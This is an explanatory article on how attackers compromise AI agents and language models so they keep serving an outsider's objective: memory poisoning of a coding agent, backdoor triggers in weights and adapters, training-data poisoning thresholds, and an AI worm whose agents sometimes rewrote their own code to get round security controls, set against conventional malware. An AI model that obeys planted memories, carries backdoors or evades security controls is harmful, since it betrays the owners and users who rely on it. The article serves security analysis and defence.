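# Compromised learning systems that keep pursuing an attacker's objective without human control

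## What is a compromised learning system, and when does it act on its own?

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the programs, data and permissions around that model. It is compromised when an outsider has made it serve the outsider's purposes instead of its owner's. Much of the earlier research on such attacks concerned systems that sort things, such as image classifiers and virus scanners, which attackers tried to make give wrong answers. Language models have widened the problem because many of them now run as agents. A program puts the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. An agent can finish a long task with nobody watching, so if an attacker replaces the task, the agent may keep working for the attacker long after receiving the last instruction.

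Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that reads its source code repositories, writes and tests changes, and keeps notes on the team's preferences, which it reloads at the start of every session. An outsider who wants the company's secret access keys gets a false entry into those notes saying that company policy is to put keys in the source code, where anyone with a copy of the code can read them. The outsider then does nothing more. Employees keep giving the agent ordinary work, which it does well, but it also keeps putting keys in the code.

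The company is invented, but researchers at Cisco did something close to this to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They changed the notes it keeps as memory, and the change affected every project and session and survived reboots. They first tried a harmless instruction to start each answer with a fixed phrase, and the phrase appeared in response to every prompt. They then altered the notes to favour bad security practice and asked where to keep an access key. The agent recommended a source file, advised against the usual safer places, offered to set up the files and gave no warning. Cisco published demonstrations but no success rates, and Anthropic has since changed the product so that these notes are no longer included in the model's foundational instructions.

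### The parts an attacker can change

The agent is built around a language model. The model's weights are the numbers that determine its outputs, and training sets them using examples called training data. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and permissions. In the Cisco case, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

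*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives four conditions that a harness must meet. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, without which the system answers once and stops. It must give the model tools to perceive and alter something outside itself, without which the system can only produce text. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's context, the text that the model can read at a given moment. It must also have at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Macedo treats memory that survives between sessions as optional, although the coding-agent example depends entirely on it.

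When an employee asks for a new payment page, the harness combines its standing instructions, notes from memory, descriptions of the available tools and the request into one text. The model reads this text and writes a next action, such as opening a file. The harness checks the action against its permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and writes another action, and this repeats until the page works. Instructions and data arrive in the same stream, and the model can't reliably distinguish a sentence that has authority from one that only appears to, so a line in a notes file can strongly influence what the model does.

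How long an attacker's change lasts depends on where it is made, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes the possible places. An attacker can put the behaviour into the model's weights by controlling training, contaminating the training data or distributing an altered copy of the model. The behaviour is then copied along with the model and remains when a conversation is cleared. A change to memory lasts as long as the memory store and can reach other users who share it. Changes to startup instructions, tool descriptions and plug-ins persist across restarts if the harness reloads them, and a plug-in with a shared update channel can deliver the same change to many customers at once. An email or web page that the agent reads usually stops affecting it when the conversation ends.

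An implant is the lasting change, in any of these places, that carries the attacker's objective. A backdoor is an implant that leaves behaviour normal until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. Matsuoka writes the backdoor as a policy with two branches. The probability of an action *a* depends on the weights θ, the current input *x*, the surroundings *e* (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the memory *m* and the state of the harness *h*. A trigger function T(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

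- if T = 0, the system draws *a* from the benign policy;
- if T = 1, the system draws *a* from the malicious policy.

The formula is useful because it applies wherever the compromise is located. An attacker can produce the same two branches by altering θ, or by leaving θ unchanged and altering *m*, *e* or *h*. Someone who tested the company's model in a chat window without any of its notes loaded would find nothing wrong with it.

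Tools and credentials seldom hold the attacker's objective, but they determine what the system can do to pursue it. A model on an isolated machine cannot send anything out, whatever its weights encode. An uncompromised model that is easily tricked can do serious damage if it has powerful credentials. Permissions also limit what the system can do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a permission model as the part that sorts actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need a user's approval and those it may never take. It also separates guidance that the model reads from rules that other software enforces. The planted note in the company's agent is guidance, so it could not override the repository if the repository itself rejected every change that no human had reviewed.

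### Four tests

Plenty of things that go wrong with AI systems fall outside the subject, and four tests mark it off.

The first is ownership, meaning that the system belonged to someone else and the attacker subverted it. The company's agent meets this condition, since the company installed it and its staff rely on it, though what counts as subversion is debatable. In its exchange with Cisco, Anthropic held that the user account on a machine is fully trusted, that scripts running under that account are allowed by design to change the agent's settings and memories, and that users must vet the outside code they bring in. On that view, the attacker broke no security boundary. But whether the software permits a change is a poor guide to whose purposes the agent now serves. Nobody at the company wanted that note, so the agent counts as subverted.

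Persistence means that the attacker's objective outlasts the session in which the attacker planted it. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as S = (θ, M), where θ is its weights and M is its external memory, and a session C as one continuous conversation. A static agent has the same state before and after a session, so a malicious instruction in C is lost when the conversation ends. An agent that learns from experience also has an update rule. If its weights are fixed, the rule is M′ = F(M, C), which means that its memory at the start of the next session depends on its old memory and on what happened in this session. If C contains the attacker's text, F may write that text into M′, and the attacker then no longer needs to be present. Matsuoka's practical test is that an implant is durable if clearing the current context does not remove it. In Help Net Security's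 *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), one of the people behind the Claude Code demonstration calls agent memory a "persistent control surface".

A system acting on its own also lacks direction, meaning that no person chooses the steps it takes toward the attacker's objective. People give the company's agent orders all day, but those orders concern payment pages and bug fixes, and nobody tells it to place the keys. A trigger doesn't count as direction either, because it starts the behaviour without steering it. Matsuoka imagines a dormant rule that sits for months in a plug-in or a shared memory until a routine-looking email sets it off. The sender of the email may be a different person from whoever planted the rule. By contrast, an attacker with a command-and-control (C2) channel, a link for sending orders to compromised machines and receiving results, can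 direct the system as it acts. Direction comes in degrees, and an attacker who sends a fresh order once a month lies somewhere in the middle.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an experiment in poisoning agents' memories so that their behaviour would stay changed across sessions and affect future users "without further attacker interaction".

Adaptation, finally, means changing method in response to what the system observes while still pursuing the same objective. Suppose the company installs a scanner that rejects any code containing a key. An agent that has only picked up a bad habit submits the same kind of change again and fails again. An adaptive agent reads the rejection and finds another way to put the keys within the outsider's reach. A program that runs a failed command three times has not adapted, because its method is the same each time. Macedo lists such retry logic among the ordinary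 components of a harness.

### What an objective is

The tests can be applied without assuming that an AI system wants anything, although the word "objective" can suggest that it does. An old idea from psychology shows how to avoid that assumption.

James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology* (preface dated 1890), compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card forever and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. James describes the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means". He also reports that physiologists tested this idea on headless frogs. When they put acid on a frog's right knee, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used its left foot instead.

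An investigator can apply the same procedure to software by identifying the result that a behaviour brings about, removing the usual means, and checking whether the result still comes about by other means. In this behavioural sense, a system has an objective when it reaches the same end by different routes over some range of changed circumstances. James also took such behaviour as the mark of a mind, though he reports that a rival school explained even voluntary acts as mechanism. Studying the coding agent doesn't require settling that dispute. Matsuoka likewise notes that a hidden condition can switch a language model's behaviour even if the model has no intent, loyalty or consciousness.

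*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because it is hard to say exactly what the goal is. The same tennis victory may fit the goals of winning, winning by a certain margin and winning within a certain time. Similarly, a week of logs showing the coding agent writing keys into source files is compatible with an objective of exposing keys, and just as compatible with an ordinary rule about where settings belong.

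This objection seems right about logs but less damaging to experiments. A researcher who planted the objective knows what to count and can report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack met the experimenters' definition of success. Obstacles also help rule out other explanations. If the agent gets around the scanner, the simple rule about settings no longer explains what it did. In a real investigation, nobody can rerun events with the obstacles rearranged, so it may well remain unclear what the system was pursuing.

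### Five cases

| Case | Ownership | Persistence | No direction | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker makes a car misread a sign | Yes, for a moment | No | No steps to direct | No |
| An agent follows one injected email, once | Yes | No | Yes | Possible until the session ends |
| An agent follows a poisoned memory for months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the memory specifies |
| A coding model has a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the backdoor is a fixed response |
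| An ordinary botnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |

*Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020) describes three attacks on Tesla cars that the Chinese technology company Tencent demonstrated in 2019. In one of them, a small sticker on the road made the car swerve. Lohn also considers a case in which a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and points out that the car might stop anyway if its radar detected crossing traffic. This kind of attack is called evasion. The attacker finds a flaw already present in the model and supplies an input that exploits it. The attack doesn't change the model, though a sticker left on the road may fool the next car as well.

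The email is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. An agent that reads such an email can take a dozen steps on its own, and might work around an obstacle, but S is unchanged when the session closes. However, the agent only has to save a summary of the email that includes the instruction in its notes for the transient injection to become an implant.

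It is an open question whether an agent with a poisoned memory adapts its methods. Yang and colleagues exposed agents to attacker-controlled web pages, then gave them 20 unrelated tasks and counted how often they carried out a set command. Cisco showed an agent consistently giving bad advice. Both results are good evidence of persistence, but an agent could produce either with one fixed method. Whether it adapts probably depends a lot on how the implant is worded. *MemoryGraft* plants procedures, such as skipping a validation step, which the agent then imitates as though they had worked before. Such procedures leave little to adapt, whereas a planted goal leaves the agent to choose the means, which is the job the company deployed it to do.

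An attacker may have backdoored a model before the company downloaded it. Matsuoka's list of possible attackers includes the original developer, someone who retrained the model later and the service that distributed it. Even if the developer built the backdoor in from the start, the company's system has been subverted, because that system includes the company's own repositories and credentials as well as the model. Lohn compares the effect of a few poisoned training examples to a "Pavlovian bell". The comparison fits a model that writes a flawed line of code whenever the trigger appears, since the model gives a fixed response rather than finding new ways to reach a goal. A trigger that released a goal inside an agent would be different, and whether attackers can build one is a question for the backdoor experiments.

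A botnet is a network of other people's computers that an attacker has infected and commands remotely. The infection lasts, but the machines wait for orders, and when defenders block one line of attack it is the operator who thinks of another. It also contains no learning system. Yang and colleagues took the name "zombie agent" from the zombie machines of a botnet, and the likeness holds for the hidden, lasting infection. It breaks down over the orders. (Some conventional malware does run without any, so the botnet does not stand for all of it.)

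None of the five clearly passes all four tests. The company's agent passes them all only in the version of the story where it gets round the scanner. Finding persistence in one experiment and adaptation in another does not show that any system has both. Matsuoka applies the same rule to attack chains, arguing that evidence for every link shows that each link is feasible, but not that the whole chain has ever run. In the evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, he found no public record of the chain he was analysing, from dormant implant to destruction across many machines.

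### Accidents, and agents that attackers bring themselves

An agent can end up with a harmful objective without any attacker's involvement. This might happen because its training data were full of code containing keys, or because training rewarded code that ran, regardless of whether it was safe. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives. Other catalogues draw this distinction less strictly. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, separates memory poisoning from rogue agents, but TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned".

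An accidental objective is easy to confuse with an attacker's because the two can produce identical behaviour. An accidental objective can persist, run undirected and adapt. It can even arise after deployment. Yang and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents drifted into harmful behaviour through their own memory updates, with no attacker involved. An investigator can't tell from the agent's conduct alone whether the objective is an attacker's, and so has to trace where it came from. The response depends on the answer. After an attack, there is an implant to find and somebody who may be collecting the keys. After an accident in training, there is neither, and reinstalling the original model brings the fault back.

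The other neighbouring category is the attacker-supplied agent, which the attacker built or configured and runs on their own or stolen machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes two roles for a language model in a worm, which is a program or text that copies itself from one system to the next without further help from its author. In earlier work on worms that spread through AI email assistants, the model was mainly the target, or the medium through which the text travelled. In the 2026 experiment, the model carries out the attack. An agent interprets what it finds on a laboratory network, devises an attack for each machine, gains administrative access and starts copies of itself. It runs on a local model, so there is no outside AI service to monitor or switch off. Although the machines it takes over belong to victims, the learning system belonged to the attacker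 from the start, so it fails the ownership test.

NIST excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks from its inquiry, but excluding it here would discard useful evidence about autonomy. Whether an agent can pursue a goal through many steps without human direction, and change its approach when a step fails, depends on the model and the harness, not on who owns them. If a small model that anyone can download can do this in an attacker's harness, it would be surprising if a similar model in a company's coding agent could not.

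The inference is weaker than it may look, though, because the experiments used agents supplied by the attacker. An attacker who builds an agent picks its tools, writes its instructions and gives it a single task. An implant in the company's agent has to share the context with employees' requests, work with whatever tools and permissions the company has granted, and survive updates that the attacker does not control. The experiments did not test whether a planted objective would hold up under those conditions. They may also understate how much access an implant would start with, since the worm has to break into every machine it uses, whereas the coding agent already has a login to the repository.

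## How does it differ from conventional malware?

Malware has acted without an operator for decades. A worm or hidden sabotage code belongs to the attacker, runs on someone else's machine, persists, and often needs no orders after its release. But conventional malware adapts little, and it consists of code, whereas an implant in a learning system may be a sentence in a notes file. Much of current defensive practice depends on malware having both of these traits.

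### Malware that ran without an operator

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a student named Morris released a program, now known as the Morris worm, on the internet, which then had about 60,000 machines. The worm looked up other computers it could reach, broke into them and copied itself, as Spafford recounts in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003). To break in, it used flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords from lists of words, and used a feature that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. It reached an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines and infected some of them so many times that they could do no other work.

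The Morris worm was limited to the methods it had when it was released. It adapted only in the limited sense that it could try a password after failing to exploit a software flaw. It could run on only two makes of computer, and a little over a day after its release, programmers at Berkeley had published patches for every software flaw it used.

A logic bomb is even simpler. It is code hidden in a program and inactive until a certain date arrives or some other condition holds, so it has the same two branches as the backdoor formula in the previous section.

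Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, shows how much an attacker can decide in advance. It targeted a particular industrial control system, probably in Iran. Engineers often program such systems from air-gapped Windows computers, which have no internet connection. The attackers could not rely on sending commands to these computers, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the program, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Stuxnet spread over local networks and on removable drives, looked for computers with the right Siemens software, changed the code on the industrial controllers and hid the changes from their operators. When it found an internet connection, it contacted a C2 server, and copies on the same local network passed updates to one another.

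Stuxnet took a lot of foresight. Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers six months, and they would have needed the target plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment for testing. Even so, it spread well beyond the five organisations the attackers targeted, infecting about 100,000 machines by late September 2010.

WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, spread without anyone having to choose the next victim. Both exploited the same Windows flaw, for which a patch had been available for months. WannaCry encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites an estimate that NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage.

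### Botnets and the kill switch

Unlike a learning system that pursues an attacker's objective on its own, a botnet needs its operator, and defenders have exploited this. Each infected machine has to find the command-and-control (C2) server, so the malware must contain an address or a rule for working one out, and anyone who takes the program apart can read it.

Marcus Hutchins, whose job was to track and stop botnets, described how he did this in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He looked for command-and-control (C2) domains that had expired or that nobody had registered, registered them himself and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that receives the infected machines' traffic instead of the criminals. The traffic showed where the victims were. He then searched the malware for a flaw that would let him take over the botnet or shut it down through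 the same domain. In the year before WannaCry, he registered several thousand such domains.

WannaCry began by trying to connect to an unregistered domain, and carried on only if it got no answer. On 12 May 2017 Marcus Hutchins ran a sample, saw it look up the domain and registered the name as a matter of routine, which disabled every copy that contained the check. An employee who read the code told him, wrongly, that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the sample again and nothing happened. He then blocked the domain on his test machine and ran it once more, and this time it encrypted his files.

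Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy defence against analysts, who run suspicious programs on isolated machines called sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer every lookup, even for domains that don't exist, so an answer from a made-up domain reveals the sandbox. Because WannaCry always checked the same domain, every copy now behaved as though it were in a sandbox.

He also warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Two days later, *WannaCry New Variants Detected* (2017) reported a variant with a different domain, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced another the day after that. Defenders registered both domains. A further variant spread but could not encrypt anything because part of it was corrupt. In 2017 Hutchins wrote that he had stopped the spread, but in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) he writes that the kill switch stopped the ransomware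 and that the worm is still spreading. Variants that spread without encrypting may explain the discrepancy.

If an attack has no C2 channel, defenders have no domain to seize. Even when there is a channel, cutting it doesn't necessarily end the attack. In August 2010 Symantec, which was monitoring Stuxnet's C2 traffic, stopped receiving reports of new infections from Iran. Its analysts concluded that Iran had probably blocked the connections and that the infections were continuing. Without a channel, however, the attacker can't correct a mistake or call the program off. An attacker who wants stolen data also still needs a way to collect it. In the coding-agent example, the outsider collects the keys by reading the source code in the repository.

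WannaCry's check was easy to understand from its code. IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) presented a program designed to hide its check from analysts by using a neural network to recognize the intended victim from signs such as a face, a voice or a location. The demonstration hid WannaCry inside a video-conferencing application, according to SC Magazine's *IBM researchers developed AI powered malware to demonstrate future threat models* (2018). According to IBM, the network replaced a readable "if this, then that" rule with weights, and analysts could not practically list every input that might satisfy them.

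DeepLocker was a logic bomb with a learned trigger. Its neural network only recognised the victim, and the worm it then released was fixed, as in conventional malware. DeepLocker is a useful intermediate case because the attackers hid the trigger condition in a model but still wrote the attack itself in ordinary code.

### What changes

The comparison needs separate columns for attacker-supplied agents and subverted systems.

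| | Conventional malware | Attacker-supplied agent | Subverted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack logic | Written before release | Generated for each target | Generated during the work, if the implant leaves the method open |
| What carries the attack | Malicious code | A harness, an ordinary model and code written on the spot | Text in memory or settings, or altered weights |
| Copies | Identical, or a few versions | Same program, varying behaviour | May need no copies |
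| Access | Stolen | Stolen | Granted by the owner |
| What defenders must close | A fixed list of flaws | Any weakness the model can find and use | The implant and the way it got in |
| Execution | Same result in the same conditions | Frequent errors | Results vary between runs |

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a paper from a Toronto team, calls the logic of older worms "encoded" and that of its own worm "generated". A conventional attack tool may come with a huge library of exploits, but it runs checks that its author wrote and can make little use of evidence the author didn't foresee. This seriously limits the tool when a weakness has no standard form, such as one company's badly set permissions. An agent can read the settings, guess at a weakness, test the guess and try something else if it fails. A fixed program is more reliable, but it is also easier to defend against, because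 a discovery about one copy of WannaCry applied to all the others. Defenders who learn why an agent failed on one machine may still know little about what it will do on the next.

However, the harness is still a program, and every copy of it could share a mistake. That mistake might serve as a kill switch for an AI worm, as long as the agents left it unchanged. Defenders couldn't rely on the agents to do so, because the Toronto agents sometimes rewrote their own code to get round local security controls.

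#### Text in place of code

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with three older attacks, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, a script or an operating system's command line. All four work because the system fails to separate instructions from data. They differ in what carries out the instructions. A database can corrupt or leak its own contents, while a language model may be able to use every tool and permission in the application around it. Brodt and colleagues call prompts that exploit this access "promptware", which can take the form of a paragraph, an image or a sound recording.

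Signature scanning is poorly suited to detecting compromised learning systems because it compares files with distinctive patterns from malware that analysts have already captured. If an attacker plants a false policy in a coding agent's notes, the text need not contain any executable code. The attacker could word it in many ways, many of them close to something a manager might write, and a pattern broad enough to catch them all would also flag a lot of honest documentation. Altered model weights are also hard to match unless someone has already identified that particular file as malicious.

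Scanners had trouble detecting malware before language models, since criminals can already buy services that keep changing the appearance of their code. But a disguised copy of a conventional worm behaves like the original when it runs, whereas two copies of an AI worm with identical files can use different attacks on the same machine. Scanning is more useful against an attacker-supplied agent than against a subverted system, because the agent has to bring its harness, a program that analysts can capture. The model is less useful as a signature. The Toronto worm used an unaltered public model, so a scanner that flagged the file would also flag legitimate users' copies.

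#### Permissions the system already had

The coding agent already has its login to the repository, and its actions appear under an account that is supposed to act there.

Conventional malware has also exploited trust. The Morris worm used logins that machines were configured to trust. Emotet, a botnet with 1.6 million infected computers when the authorities took it down in January 2021, sent messages from victims' own email accounts, and later versions replied to emails that the victims had not yet answered. Writing on MalwareTech, Hutchins attributes Emotet's success to the trust between people who already knew each other. But Emotet had to install malicious software on a computer before it could use the victim's identity, whereas an attacker who plants a false memory in an agent uses both the agent's identity and its ability to do the work.

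#### Patching and error

A single patch can stop a worm that depends on one flaw, and a handful of patches dealt with the Morris worm. An agent that can use stolen passwords, careless settings and many software flaws may still have other ways in after a patch. Delays in patching also become more dangerous, because an agent can learn about new flaws as they are published. The Toronto worm read advisories while it ran and exploited flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. A subverted system may have no flaw to patch, since its software can be working as designed when it loads the attacker's note.

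Patching still helps against this kind of worm. All the weaknesses in the Toronto experiment were of known kinds, and each one that an owner fixes leaves an agent one fewer to find. The main results count how many machines with different flaws the worm entered. They are good evidence that it can exploit a range of weaknesses, but they don't measure how often it would find a second way into a machine after someone had closed the first.

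Generated attacks also fail much more often than tested ones. Only 44% of the Toronto worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the agent had identified the weakness and chosen a suitable technique but made errors in the attack code, such as mismatched quotation marks. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. SQL Slammer, a conventional worm from 2003, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

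A compromised model's errors give defenders time and leave traces, but the model can keep trying, and a later attempt may succeed on a machine where an earlier one failed. Its behaviour can also vary between runs, which makes it harder to investigate. Hutchins found the cause of WannaCry's behaviour by running the same sample twice and changing one thing. With a language model, a single pair of runs would prove much less, because the second might have differed even if nothing had been changed.

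### What the attacker still needs

The language model in the Toronto worm needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most office computers and practically all cameras and printers lack. Infected machines without one sent their queries to machines that had one. This spares the attacker from renting computers, but the worm depends on a scarce type of machine and on the connections to it. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* accordingly lists unusual use of local graphics processors among the signs security teams should watch for. A subverted system runs on computing power that its owner already pays for, so the attacker avoids this problem until the owner switches the system off.

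A lack of credentials limits both kinds. The success of the Toronto worm's attacks on password-protected machines often depended on whether it had already found the right password elsewhere on the network. MalwareTech recommends long-standing Windows features that keep stored credentials out of an intruder's reach and give each computer a different administrator password. These features limit even a clever model, because it cannot use a password it has no way to obtain. The permissions an owner gives an agent similarly limit what it can do if subverted, so an agent that can propose changes to one repository is much less useful to an attacker than one that can publish changes to all repositories.

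An attack also needs a network path. The Toronto test network was flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, and the paper describes this as a worst case. Dividing a network into segments works against generated attacks for the same reason it works against written ones. Stuxnet crossed an air gap only because people carried removable drives across it.

Conventional malware persists by adding itself to the programs that a computer starts automatically. An implant has to persist in something that the harness reloads, such as the weights or the memory. Many security teams are unfamiliar with these places, but their number is limited.

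### Evolution or a new class?

Security practitioners who commented on the Toronto prototype mostly thought it resembled existing threats. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that AI worms are an evolution of known problems such as automated malware, weak segmentation and poor identity control. He expected attackers to use AI to improve parts of an attack before using it to run whole worms, and said that real networks are much messier than laboratory ones. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security said that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation" and advised against buying products sold as protection from AI malware.

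Hutchins goes further on MalwareTech, writing that attackers automated mass scanning of the internet long ago and that most criminals would rather buy a proven service than build something with a language model, which runs far more slowly than ordinary code. He cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that the average time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another fell to 29 minutes in 2025, a decline that began before ChatGPT came out. He also points to a test by the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. But its performance was still improving as the testers allowed it more computation, so the result is a poor guide to what later models can do.

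flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with Hutchins's advice but fairly objects that he accepts CrowdStrike's timings while dismissing the same company's figure for the growth in AI-assisted attacks. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* disagrees with him about the threat itself, arguing that AI agents already work at machine speed and worldwide scale, and sometimes surpass elite human hackers.

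The Toronto researchers call their worm a "fundamentally new class of threat" because it generates attacks for each target, replicates itself and runs its model on hijacked computers, a combination they say nobody had demonstrated before. The label deserves some suspicion, since IBM also described DeepLocker as a "novel class" of attack in 2018. But the Toronto worm is a bigger departure from conventional malware than DeepLocker, which changed only how a fixed attack recognised its victim. The worm composed different attacks for Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, including some for weaknesses that had no ready-made exploit.

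The two sides largely address different questions. Horwitz and Wilkes consider what an organisation should do, and they are right that an AI worm must use the same entry points as any other intruder. The Toronto team considers what happens after a defender closes one of those entry points. It is right that a program able to look for another one undermines a defence that has ended many outbreaks, in which someone captures a sample, finds what every copy depends on and removes it. The experiment also supports the practitioners' caution about real networks, since every target had a planted weakness and none was running security software.

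Both sides describe an intruder that the attacker supplies, so the practitioners' analogy fits a subverted system less well. Wilkes's list does include minimizing the permissions of non-human accounts, which would limit what the company's coding agent could do in response to a planted note. But most of the other measures are meant to detect unfamiliar machines, software or behaviour, and the company installed this agent itself and expects it to edit code all day.

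## Can an attacker build an objective into the model itself?

A company can install an implant itself by downloading a model that already contains one. Experiments since 2024 have shown that an attacker can train a language model to work normally until a certain condition is met and then do something harmful. They have also shown that this behaviour can survive further training by the model's new owner. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that an attacker can train in an objective, meaning a goal that the model finds another way to achieve when the usual way is blocked.

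### How the weights change

Training gives a model an example, measures the error in its prediction and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. This process is the same no matter who wrote the example. If enough examples pair a trigger with a harmful output, the model learns that pairing too. The learned pairing makes the weights slightly different but adds no malicious code that an inspector could find.

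Developers usually train a model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples to teach it a job, such as answering questions or repairing software. Anyone who can publish or edit web pages has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but outside contractors often supply it, and an attacker might infiltrate one of them. Researchers know less about how practical that would be.

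Whoever trains a model has far more control over it than someone who slips a few documents into its training data. This includes the original developer and anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and uploads the result.

An attacker doesn't have to distribute a whole model either. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies an existing model. In the common type known as LoRA, a large table of weights W stays as it was, and the software adds a correction to it:

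W′ = W + BA

B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A together might hold 128,000. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *SilentCall* that this can be enough for a backdoor.

Finally, an attacker can swap the model file. Matsuoka points out that people who merge models, or compress them to run on cheaper machines, also publish altered weights, and that an intruder in a download service could replace a good copy with a bad one. A company that downloads the bad copy then runs a model its staff didn't choose.

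### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

In the backdoor formula from the first section, the system follows its malicious policy when the trigger function T equals 1 and its benign policy when T equals 0. In a weight backdoor, the weights encode the two policies and the trigger test, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's notes or settings.

The attacker wants the agent to take the malicious action often when the trigger is present (T = 1), never take it when the trigger is absent (T = 0), and otherwise work normally. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measure these separately, as the attack success rate, the false triggering rate and the share of normal tasks that the agent completes. A company that tests a model before buying it usually sees only the share of normal tasks completed.

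Suppose the trigger would appear in one test in a million. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about 99% for 10,000 tests. But an attacker can make the trigger much more likely to appear in use by putting it in a file or web page that the agent is likely to read. Some triggers cannot appear in tests of the model alone. Matsuoka lists conditions such as a particular tool, a particular set of permissions or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

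Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that behaved well until the system clock reached a chosen year, which makes the backdoor a logic bomb stored in the model's weights. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of their larger model averaged about the same as the original. The smaller poisoned models scored about six percentage points lower, but fine-tuning a model for one task often makes it slightly worse at others, so the drop would hardly have exposed the backdoor.

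### How much poison it takes

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They also trained extra models on more or less text and ran every configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

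The attack trained models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. The team measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

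Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, larger training sets help the attacker, who has more places to put the same 250 documents.

Making a model produce gibberish could disrupt a service, but it wouldn't let an attacker steal anything. The team chose gibberish because it shows up immediately after pretraining. They found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned another to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the long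 process that turns a raw model into a product, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples.

Training an agent to issue a hidden command probably takes more poisoned examples than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. In 161 training runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, no attack worked with fewer than 750. The comparison is loose, because Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model while Souly and colleagues pretrained new ones. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Near the 750-example threshold, the outcome also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training error had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who only contributes data and can't test the finished model could not tell how well the attack had worked.

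### Backdoors that act

An agent with a backdoor can take actions as well as write text. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to run commands on a computer, navigate websites and shop online. They poisoned half of the training data with covert actions. When the trigger appeared, the agent would download and run a malicious program, click a hidden button or buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time, and the agents took no covert action without the trigger. For the web tasks, a page or product listing could contain the trigger, so the attacker never had to communicate with the agent directly.

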